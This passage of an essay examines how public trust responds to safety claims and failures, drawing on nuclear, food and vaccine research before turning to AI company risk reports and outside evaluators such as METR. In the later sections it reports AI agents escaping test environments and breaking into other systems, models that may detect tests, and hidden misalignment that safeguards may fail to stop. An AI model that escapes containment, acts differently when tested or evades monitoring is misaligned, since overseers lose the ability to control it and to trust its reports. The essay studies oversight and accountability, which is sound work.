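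The gap between perception and influence is less certain than the title suggests. The stronger warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These drops could be due to chance, but the margins of error include drops as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The warnings may therefore have had a useful effect that the study was too small to confirm. The result on making amends is firmer for the strongest warning, because the margin of error stops at 0.09, below that threshold.

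People can therefore trust a system less and still follow its advice. A safety claim may also make a chatbot seem more trustworthy without changing how people use it.

### When the accusation is unfair

A company that does good safety work also has to publicize it, so that customers can choose the more careful company and researchers elsewhere can copy its methods. The LessWrong post concedes that greenwashing often does some good. It suggests that hotel signs discouraging guests from having their towels washed are probably mildly good for the environment, even if they also save the hotel money, and that some of the people who put them up probably care about the cause.

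Intent is hard to prove because sincere and cynical companies may publish the same sentence. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that companies leave themselves room for failure when they stress how unpredictable AI is. That may be so, but OpenAI's statement is also true, and a company that left it out would reassure people more than it should. In the carbon tax experiments, telling people frankly that a measure was weak restored support for a stronger one. If critics treat every such admission as an excuse, companies have a reason to stop making them.

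A small model shows what happens when critics accuse everyone. Let *B* be the value to a company of being believed when it says it is careful, and *c* the cost of actually being careful. People believe a careful company with probability *h*, and a careless company that makes the same claims with probability *d*. The careful company gains *hB* − *c* and the careless one gains *dB*, so care pays only if

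(*h* − *d*) × *B* > *c*.

Suppose *B* is 10 and *c* is 4. If people believe careful companies 90% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, the left side is 7, which is more than *c*, so care is profitable. If they believe all companies equally often, whether 90% or 10% of the time, the left side is 0. Distrusting every company therefore removes the commercial reward for care as completely as trusting every company does.

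Used-car buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this economic idea to AI, whose users often cannot verify a system's quality themselves. Its results suggest that even partial disclosure can help people choose.

Critics can avoid most of the argument about motives by asking whether a claim would give a reasonable reader a false belief. By that standard, Google DeepMind's use of the BBQ results was misleading even if it was an honest mistake, and the right response was to correct it.

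### Telling costly commitments from cheap ones

A promise is good evidence of care if a careless company would find it expensive to make. Suppose being trusted is worth £10 million to a company. Publishing an outsider's full test results would cost a careful company £1 million but a careless one £20 million, because the careless company's results would reveal serious faults and drive customers away. Only the careful company would publish. Stating that safety is a priority costs neither company anything, so both would do it, and readers couldn't use the statement to tell them apart.

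The table shows how a company could turn some familiar kinds of claim into ones that outsiders can check. The examples are invented.

| Cheap claim | Checkable version | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| We invest heavily in safety | 20% of our computing power this year goes to safety research | An auditor's reading of the usage records |
| This is our safest model yet | It flatters users less than other models of equal capability | Scores on a sycophancy test, set against capability scores |
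| Experts tested the model before release | An outside group had the final version for four weeks and could publish its findings freely | A statement from the group about dates and terms |
| We will not release a dangerous model | We will delay release if the model passes this score on this test | Test scores and release dates |
| We always review our policies | We will announce any weakening 90 days ahead and keep the old text online | Comparison of the two texts |

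OpenAI's promise of computing power shows that a precise number is not enough if outsiders cannot see the records. A company's past behaviour is also useful evidence, especially if it has delayed a release or given up a profitable use at a visible cost. Even that evidence can be ambiguous, because a company may delay a model for commercial reasons and call it caution.

These tests would help a regulator or a journalist more than an ordinary customer. In the investment experiment, the mathematical proof was far harder to fake than a general claim of quality, but it did not increase trust compared with giving no information. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood seals for this kind of proof the least but wanted such checks the most. The public seems to want strong evidence of safety without being able to recognize it, so it matters a lot whether someone with access checks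 what the companies publish, as METR has begun to do with their risk reports.

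## How trust falls after failures and whether it returns

A misleading claim about safety can go unchallenged for years, until an accident or an inquiry exposes it. If every failure removed only the trust an organization did not deserve, over-reassurance would eventually correct itself. Some psychologists think failures do more damage than that, because one mistake can destroy trust that took decades to build. Others think most people explain a failure in whatever way fits their existing opinion, so trusted organizations lose less trust than they should.

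### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust builds slowly but can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake", an idea called the asymmetry principle. The evidence came from a survey in which participants read 45 short news items about a fictitious nuclear power plant, 26 good and 19 bad, and rated how far each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management* (1998), the archived record of the data.

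Slovic originally reported only the most extreme answers, but Eiser and White reanalysed all of them. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad items lowered trust by 4.73 on average and good items raised it by 3.07. If these effects add up, three good items roughly make up for two bad ones. The asymmetry is clear but much milder than the word "destroyed" suggests.

Falsified records damaged trust the most, followed by employees who were drunk on the job. Among the 26 good items, the news that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised trust the most. Five years without problems ranked only 14th, and one year ranked 23rd.

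That low ranking fits one of Slovic's reasons for the asymmetry. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often just that nothing went wrong. A day of safe operation can't be counted as a specific number of good events, and newspapers don't report it. People also tend to pay more attention to bad news and find it more believable. Once people distrust an organization, they interpret later events in that light, which reinforces their distrust.

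These reasons apply better to single events than to policies. In the original data, bad events changed trust about twice as much as good events (5.10 and 2.50), but bad policies changed it only slightly more than good ones (4.35 and 3.64). White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, repeated the comparison with new items and a scale from −3 to +3. Good and bad policies at a nuclear plant had nearly the same effect (1.69 and 1.68), while bad events still had a larger effect than good ones (1.55 and 0.83). Only 36 people appear to have rated the nuclear plant in that study, judging by the published statistics. All these participants were predicting their own reactions to one-line news items, and they might react differently to a real accident.

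Giving more weight to bad news isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a badly run one has a 10% chance. A woman who lives nearby thinks there is a 20% chance that the plant is badly run. By Bayes' rule, an accident should raise her estimate to 71%, while a year without one should lower it only to about 18.5%. After an accident, it would take about 24 quiet years for her estimate to return to 20%. People who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly may therefore be responding reasonably to the evidence, at least where accidents are rare. However, the calculation assumes that the plant stays as it was. If new managers take over after the accident, she can learn much less from the old record.

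### How earlier opinions change the effect

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, asked people about good and bad news from the nuclear power and food industries. Both kinds of news affected trust, but people who already distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing either kind. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people found bad news more informative than good news. They also saw good news as less positive than trusting people did.

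For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 British people about genetically modified (GM) food. Overall, bad news affected trust more than good news did, as in Slovic's survey. But British opinion leaned against GM food, so people may have just accepted the news that suited them. Respondents with clear views for or against GM food did interpret events to fit those views. Those in the middle still gave more weight to bad news, which an existing opinion cannot easily explain.

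The two accounts therefore make different predictions about a failure.

| View of the organization beforehand | If the asymmetry principle holds for everyone | If earlier opinions filter the news |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Trust falls sharply and returns slowly | Trust falls a little, because people see the failure as an exception |
| Undecided | Trust falls sharply and returns slowly | People have no firm view to defend, so the news can move them a long way |
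| Distrusting | Trust falls further if it can | Trust hardly changes, and later good news does little to raise it |

Part of this filtering is reasonable too. Suppose three neighbours of the same plant put the chance that it is badly run at 1%, 50% and 95%, and an accident is ten times as likely at a badly run plant. After an accident, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 9%, 91% and 99.5%. All three reason correctly, but the undecided neighbour moves by 41 points and the others by less than 10. Filtering becomes a mistake when people distort the evidence, for example by assuming that an accident at a plant they like must have been sabotage.

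A failure should therefore change national opinion most where many people are undecided. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports Ortwin Renn's conclusion that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had a larger and longer effect on opinion in countries that received more fallout and in countries where more people had been indifferent to nuclear power.

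### Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Until then, Japanese officials had been very confident in nuclear power, and the government's 2010 energy plan would have raised its share of electricity from 26% to nearly 50% by 2030. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident described a widespread assumption in Japan that the plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Before 2011, Japan had had fatal accidents at two nuclear sites, and a 2007 earthquake had caused a leak of radioactive water at a third.

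Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission to investigate the causes of the accident and the emergency response. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to NEI Magazine's *A manmade accident*. They found that the relationship between the regulator and Tepco, the company that ran the plant, amounted to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. beSpacific's *Report* quotes their conclusion that the accident was "clearly 'manmade'" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. They blamed how these organizations worked together more than the competence of any individual. The direct causes had been foreseeable, and safety requirements the commission considered basic had not been met.

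Much of the Japanese public had never shared the official confidence. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys from January 2007 and July 2011. The share of people who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% to 9%. Willingness to accept new plants if they would help tackle climate change fell from just over 30% to just over 20%. Even support for new plants if they were safer fell from 41% to 30%.

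The surveys questioned different people each time, so they can't show who changed their mind. But if 19% of people trusted the rules in 2007 and 9% did in 2011, more than half of those who had trusted them must have stopped, assuming the population stayed much the same. Earlier trust did not prevent this loss, which fits the asymmetry principle better than the idea that people forgive what they trust. People may find such a large accident in their own country too hard to explain away.

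In Britain, worry about nuclear power did not rise after the Fukushima disaster. The share of people who were very or fairly concerned about it fell from 54% in 2010 to 47% in August 2011, and the share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits fell from 36% to 28%. The disaster is unlikely to have reassured people, and changes in the survey may explain some of the drop. Poortinga and colleagues note that the 2011 survey was online, while interviewers had visited people's homes for the earlier ones. More people also chose "don't know" or "none of these" in 2011, which lowers the other shares. Still, there is no sign of a collapse like the one in Japan.

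Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed residents of German-speaking Switzerland in the autumn of 2010, before the Fukushima accident, and 463 of them answered again in March and October 2011. Their acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately on average, but their earlier attitudes were closely related to their later ones. People who had been more accepting than others before the accident largely remained so afterward. Attitudes can be strongly correlated over time even when everyone's opinion changes. If everyone's acceptance fell by exactly one point, for example, the correlation between the surveys would be perfect. The accident and people's earlier opinions therefore both mattered.

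### Whether the loss lasted, and whether it was a mistake

Swiss trust in the authorities and plant operators seems to have recovered fairly well within about a year. But when Kristiansen and colleagues compared surveys from 2012, 2013 and 2014, they found that opinion of nuclear power itself had become only slightly more positive. People can regain trust in those who manage a hazard and still not want the hazard.

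Japanese officials still saw a crisis of trust more than five years after the Fukushima accident. *The improvised expert* describes a food safety workshop that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency held in Fukushima in November 2016 at the request of Japan's Cabinet Office. The organizers tried to present experts whom a distrustful public would find credible. The workshop is evidence of what officials believed about the public, but their belief may have been out of date.

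Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, object to what they call the "trust deficit model", which treats every fall in trust as damage that someone has to repair. The model assumes that someone knows how worried people should be and deserves their trust. Neither assumption held in Japan before 2011. The rules were inadequate, so people who stopped believing in them were correcting a mistake (in the notation of the first section, *ê* was falling towards *e*). Poortinga and colleagues likewise conclude that earlier distrust was partly warranted.

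The people who had distrusted the rules all along were right, but this did not protect them. Japan's anti-nuclear movement was smaller than those in Europe and the United States, and environmental groups had little access to the officials who made policy. The regulators and the company could have prevented the accident, but they were dangerously complacent. Public worry makes a hazard safer only if the public can influence whoever controls it, so most people's existing worry about AI is not enough to make it safer.

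A justified loss of trust can also last after the reasons for it are gone. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and people who judge the new one by the old one's record could now be underestimating it. They could equally be right, if the new regulator has inherited the old one's habits, and the fall in trust alone doesn't show which is true.

Fear of losing trust can change policy before any loss happens. German Chancellor Angela Merkel had strongly supported nuclear power, but after Fukushima she announced that the residual risk was no longer acceptable. Bearth and Siegrist think German politicians were partly afraid of losing the public's trust just before elections. German reactors were no more dangerous than a month earlier, though the accident had shown that a technically advanced country could fail to prevent a meltdown. Bearth and Siegrist also point out that lower perceived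 benefits explained the drop in acceptance better than higher perceived risk did. Many people saw little point in keeping nuclear power because they thought Germany could replace it easily, so a fall in acceptance is a poor measure of a fall in trust.

Trust can even fall after a success. If health authorities act early and stop an epidemic, people may conclude that there was never much danger and that the authorities overreacted. An AI institute could lose trust in the same way if it persuaded a company to delay a model that later seemed harmless, because nobody can see the harm the delay prevented.

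### AI agents that got out of their tests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. The AI Security Institute, which exists partly to catch such problems, disclosed its own testing accident in August. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web.

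In Slovic's survey, disclosure seemed to limit the loss of trust. A serious accident that the plant brought under control was among the bad events that lowered trust least, while a cover-up was among those that lowered it most, and telling neighbours about problems raised trust. A company may still be tempted to hide an incident. Suppose it would lose 2 units of trust by disclosing the incident and 6 if it were caught hiding it. Hiding it then has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Inspectors who raise that chance give even a cynical company a reason to disclose.

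Polls from before and after the news show no sign of a general collapse in confidence. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, which followed warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Support for regulation rose more clearly. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025.

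The flat result is what we would expect if people interpret news through the opinions they already hold. Most Americans already distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so news of escaped agents would mostly have confirmed what they believed. The result is only weak evidence against the asymmetry principle, though, because people who had no trust in the companies' leaders could not lose any, and because Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's daily lives. Someone could be horrified by the incidents without expecting an agent to break into their own computer.

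The total can stay the same even when many people change their minds. If 5% of people began to expect harm after reading about the agents, and another 5% stopped expecting it because a chatbot had been useful to them, the total would stay at 53%. With about 1,000 people in each of two polls, a real change of three or four points could also easily go undetected, and a rise of six points would be only a little larger than chance alone might produce.

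Navigator's two polls on regulation were also ten months apart, and much else happened in between. In October, Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI. 44% chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams to threats to humanity, while 35% chose the economy and 35% chose the effects on society. Some of the new demand for regulation may therefore come from people who worry about their jobs and have not heard of an escaped agent.

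The timing of a rise in AI's political prominence is more suggestive. The share of people who named AI as a top-five political issue rose by about half a point a month, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, and then by five points a month, to 16% in September and 21% in October. The agent incidents could plausibly have contributed to the faster rise. But the months before a national election are full of political news, and nobody asked these respondents why they had chosen AI.

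The Fukushima studies suggest how researchers could do better. A team that already has a panel of respondents can question them again soon after an incident, as Siegrist and Visschers did. If a survey is under way when the news breaks, researchers can compare people who answered the day before with those who answered the day after. They would need to check that the two groups were otherwise alike, since late respondents may differ from early ones. They would also need to ask about trust in particular organizations, because neither poll shows whether anyone came to trust a testing institute less.

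### When one failure discredits a whole field

One of Slovic's bad items was an accident at a nuclear plant in another state. It lowered trust in the local plant's managers, who had nothing to do with the accident, though less than most of the other bad items did.

How far distrust spreads seems to depend on what people think caused the failure. After Chernobyl, Eiser and his colleagues found that people's attitudes were closely related to whether they blamed that reactor and how its staff ran it, or nuclear technology in general. Similarly, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, many British people may have thought that a tsunami was not going to hit Britain. Press coverage showed the same split. Bearth and Siegrist cite research that found German and Swiss media discussed their own countries' plants, while British and French media concentrated on the tsunami. This coverage may have shaped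 public opinion or reflected it.

A distant accident doesn't necessarily change public opinion. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* used opinion data collected in at least 23 countries between 1996 and 2016 to test a model in which the accident directly shifts opinion. Apart from a country's dependence on nuclear energy, the model's predictors explained little of the change in opinion.

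People who lose trust in an organization over one hazard may also distrust it on another. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the British government insisted that beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", could not make people ill. In March 1996 it announced that a new fatal brain disease in ten young people might be linked to beef, and beef consumption fell by 40%. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) cites the view that the episode left "extreme mistrust" of the agriculture ministry, which also dealt with GM crops.

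Confidence in the people responsible for biotechnology then fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999. It fell for companies, universities and government, even though universities had not assured the public that beef was safe. BSE does not explain the whole decline, because GM food had its own scares in those years. In 1998 a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats, and the media covered the claim heavily even though most scientific societies rejected it.

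The AI incidents look like the kind of failure that lowers trust in other organizations too. When two rival companies report much the same problem, a reasonable person would suspect their shared methods rather than one company's careless management, and might then expect trouble at a third company that has reported nothing. Most people also know very little about who tests AI, so they may not distinguish an independent evaluator from the companies it evaluates.

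Losing trust in all the companies is justified if they share a weakness, but otherwise the careful ones lose trust because of others' mistakes. Outsiders can tell which is happening only if somebody investigates the causes and publishes them, as the commission did in Japan.

### What brings trust back

British confidence in the people responsible for biotechnology rose from 34% to 50% in the three years to 2002, ending well above its level before the scares. It rose even though the public learned in May 2000 that farmers had unknowingly planted thousands of acres of unapproved GM oilseed rape. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust always returns slowly. James and Marks speculate that people who know more about science react less strongly to bad news.

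Their own account of the press suggests a simpler explanation. Coverage of agricultural biotechnology peaked in 1999, then declined and became somewhat more positive. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a similar pattern in earlier research on GM food, where worry rose and fell with media attention. Perceived benefits stayed low for at least another year.

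If trust recovers because newspapers lose interest, the recovery is not evidence that anyone fixed the problem. People could gradually become as over-reassured as they were before the failure. For an organization that has changed nothing, waiting may even be the easiest way to regain trust.

There is little research on deliberate efforts to repair trust. Openness seems to help, but not enough to restore trust by itself. Conchie and Burns, in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work. Open communication raised their trust in the people managing those risks, but this gain was smaller than the loss of trust the study also measured.

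Measures that give outsiders some power look more promising. In Slovic's survey, the local board that could close the plant was rated as raising trust the most. When Poortinga and Pidgeon asked what would maintain trust in the regulation of GM food, the most important conditions included labels, public consultation, a test for GM produce, and company liability for any damage. Most of these would let people check a company's claims or make it pay for being wrong. But all the answers were about hypothetical measures, and keeping trust may be easier than regaining it.

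White and Eiser's results also suggest that a lasting change of policy wins more trust than a single success. After its accident, the AI Security Institute put stricter controls on its tests and published them, which is the kind of policy change that should help restore trust. No poll has measured whether it did, and probably few people had heard of the accident. Whether the institute deserves to regain the trust of those who had depends on how many agents have escaped its tests since it resumed them.

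## What makes trust follow actual safety performance

Outsiders have no running count of the agents that escape the AI Security Institute's tests, so they can hardly adjust their trust in the institute to match. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who discussed trust in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002, has long argued that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than to increase trust overall. O'Neill judges trustworthiness by whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. By that standard, a campaign that made people trust every AI company a little more would do harm if some of the companies didn't deserve it.

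Restaurants in Wales come close to meeting the standard. Council officers inspect each kitchen against published criteria and give it a hygiene rating from 0 to 5, which the law requires the restaurant to display at the entrance. Customers deciding whether to eat there can therefore see a measure of performance from someone with no share in the profits.

AI lacks a comparable measure, because nobody can show people the true figure for a catastrophe that has never happened. The students tested by Twyman and colleagues could check their advisers against the true figures, but they still put more trust in advisers of their own sex and age group, which had nothing to do with accuracy.

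Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish models' scores on behavioural tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds the companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. On this view, outside investigators should spend less effort checking existing claims and more producing evidence.

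### What "low risk" meant in Anthropic's report

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, as "low". The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low". Someone who heard only the new rating could have taken it as good news, even though the rated risk had risen.

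Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, some much weaker than others. For example, it calls severe hidden misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but considers the company's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It also acknowledges that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

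Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

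Some invented numbers show why the reason for a low rating matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 5% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

A reader who hears only that the risk is low may imagine a very capable model behind excellent safeguards. If the reader assumes that the model could certainly cause a catastrophe but that the safeguards would fail only 4% of the time, the answer is the same:

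0.2 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.008.

The reader correctly puts the total risk at 0.8% but thinks the safeguards stop 96% of catastrophes, when they stop 20%. This mistake does no harm until the company releases a more capable model. If the chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe rises from 5% to 50%, the actual risk rises to 8%, while the reader still expects 0.8%.

For at least a year, METR has based its conclusions partly on models' limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

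A low risk rating that depends on what models can't yet do may not stay accurate for long, so it should have an expiry date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

An evaluator can also agree with a company's conclusion while rejecting its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that became available after the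 model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

### What evaluators can see and publish

The October review of the misalignment rating was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement with Anthropic is weaker confirmation than it may sound, because both judgments drew on evidence Anthropic had selected.

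METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

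Giving outside evaluators more access has not always given the public more evidence. METR saw extensive internal data for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. The company wanted to keep other developers from using it, which may be a good reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence.

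This arrangement falls short of what Cotra recommends. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, and a company can choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Publishing the evidence and methods lets other scientists check the evaluator and lets rival companies copy whatever works.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's conditions for independence concern money and operations, so an evaluator can meet them and still be reluctant to embarrass friends at the company.

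A group with no authority over a company can still improve what the public knows about it, even if it can't stop a dangerous release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for cases in which the models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. METR had not yet examined the records, so Anthropic found the fourth case through preparing to show its records to an outside group.

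### Grades for companies and their promises

Unlike a review of a single company, the AI Safety Index tries to help people choose between companies. The non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes it, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The panel relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so it could not check what happened inside them. The institute doesn't sell an AI model, but it does campaign for much tighter limits on advanced AI.

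Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero. But the researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a zero means a company had published no evidence of good security, and it may have had reasons to keep the details secret.

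| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Limits on their independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or cut the review, but made no cuts | Risk probably low, but evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| METR, November 2026 | Extensive internal data from Anthropic | Anthropic cut most of the most informative evidence | Models improving about twice as fast |
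| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Public documents and companies' answers | The publisher campaigns for limits on AI | C+ to D− |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public documents | No access that a company could withdraw | Best score 83%, average a little over half |

Assessors who needed a company's permission got more access than those who didn't. A regulator with the power to demand documents could avoid this trade-off. In the meantime, one evaluator could examine several companies on similar terms. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Because the companies took part voluntarily, it also matters which ones did not take part.

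Scores for keeping promises can also mislead because a company can change its promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy drops its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not he is right, an audit against the new policy would not count the dropped commitment as a broken promise. Audits should therefore also score companies against the original promise and report the change.

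Few ordinary users will look up any of these results. Most people who learn about METR's review will do so from a headline, and a short one like "evaluator agrees risk is low" leaves out METR's questions about the methodology. A headline can include both points, as Mowshowitz's did with "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

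Companies and agencies often don't mention their doubts because they expect to lose trust if they do. *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1995) tested this with invented news stories about an environmental agency. Discussing the uncertainty in a risk estimate made the agency seem more honest to some readers, but also less competent.

In *"Good guys" are more likely to cut ethical corners of trust*, risk communication consultant Sandman (2011) considers both effects good. He thinks excessive faith in officials' competence leads people to feel disappointed and betrayed. In the notation of the first section, lower trust in competence reduces *ê*, which is an improvement if *ê* was too high. If people already underestimate an agency, the same admission makes their estimate even less accurate.

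Later experiments suggest that communicating uncertainty causes only a small loss of trust, which depends on the wording. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figures and their source only slightly less. Most of that drop came from vague verbal statements that a figure was uncertain, and numerical ranges reduced trust less.

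Similarly, a 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice found that expressing uncertainty as ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none, while reporting disagreement among experts often had negative effects. Much of the uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk is disagreement among experts, who have no agreed range to publish. Being open about this uncertainty may therefore reduce trust more than being open about uncertainty in an unemployment figure.

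Being frank can also change what people do. Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark, and openly described the drawbacks of a COVID-19 vaccine to some of them. This raised trust in the health authorities but made people less willing to take the vaccine. That reluctance is harmful if the vaccine is good, but reluctance to use an AI agent with unrepaired faults may be the right response.

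False confidence does harm later, when the facts change. In an experiment by Batteux and colleagues (2022), British adults read either a confident or a more cautious announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine and then received conflicting information. Those who had read the confident version reacted worse. An AI company that calls its model safe risks a similar reaction if testers later find problems.

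Precision can matter as much as admitting doubt. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. "Less than two" could also describe a factor of 1.1. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it could have said so in the same sentence.

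### The case for reassurance

Excessive fear also harms people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Flying was still much safer than driving, and officials who could have persuaded travellers of this would have saved lives.

Distrust also does harm. The experience with masks in Singapore suggests that an AI institute nobody believed would struggle to get users to act on an urgent warning. Constant alarm might have the same effect, because users who hear that every model is dangerous have no reason to take special care with a model that really is dangerous.

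None of this requires hiding doubts. In 2011, German authorities first blamed an *E. coli* outbreak on salad vegetables such as cucumbers, then later identified sprouts as the source. Sandman guesses that if officials had admitted from the start that they might be wrong, people would have avoided the cucumbers just as carefully and been readier to hear about the sprouts. This is only a guess, but it fits the vaccine experiment.

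Sandman also warns that trusted organizations are tempted to exaggerate because they expect to get away with it. The remedy is to give outsiders, such as inspectors, ways to catch them. Customers can then relax without reading a company's records themselves, and their relief is justified because it depends on the inspectors' power rather than on how the company sounds.

Good news about safety is more useful when the organization also reports its limits. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude, the company's own AI model, then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search of that size gives readers good reason to be somewhat reassured, but they can also see that the company used its own model and that its previous search had missed a case.

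### Rewriting a vague assurance

Suppose a company announces a new AI agent with the sentence "Independent experts have rigorously tested our agent, and the risk is low." Nothing in it is necessarily false, but a customer cannot tell what the experts tried, what they found, or why the risk is low. A better version, with invented details, might read:

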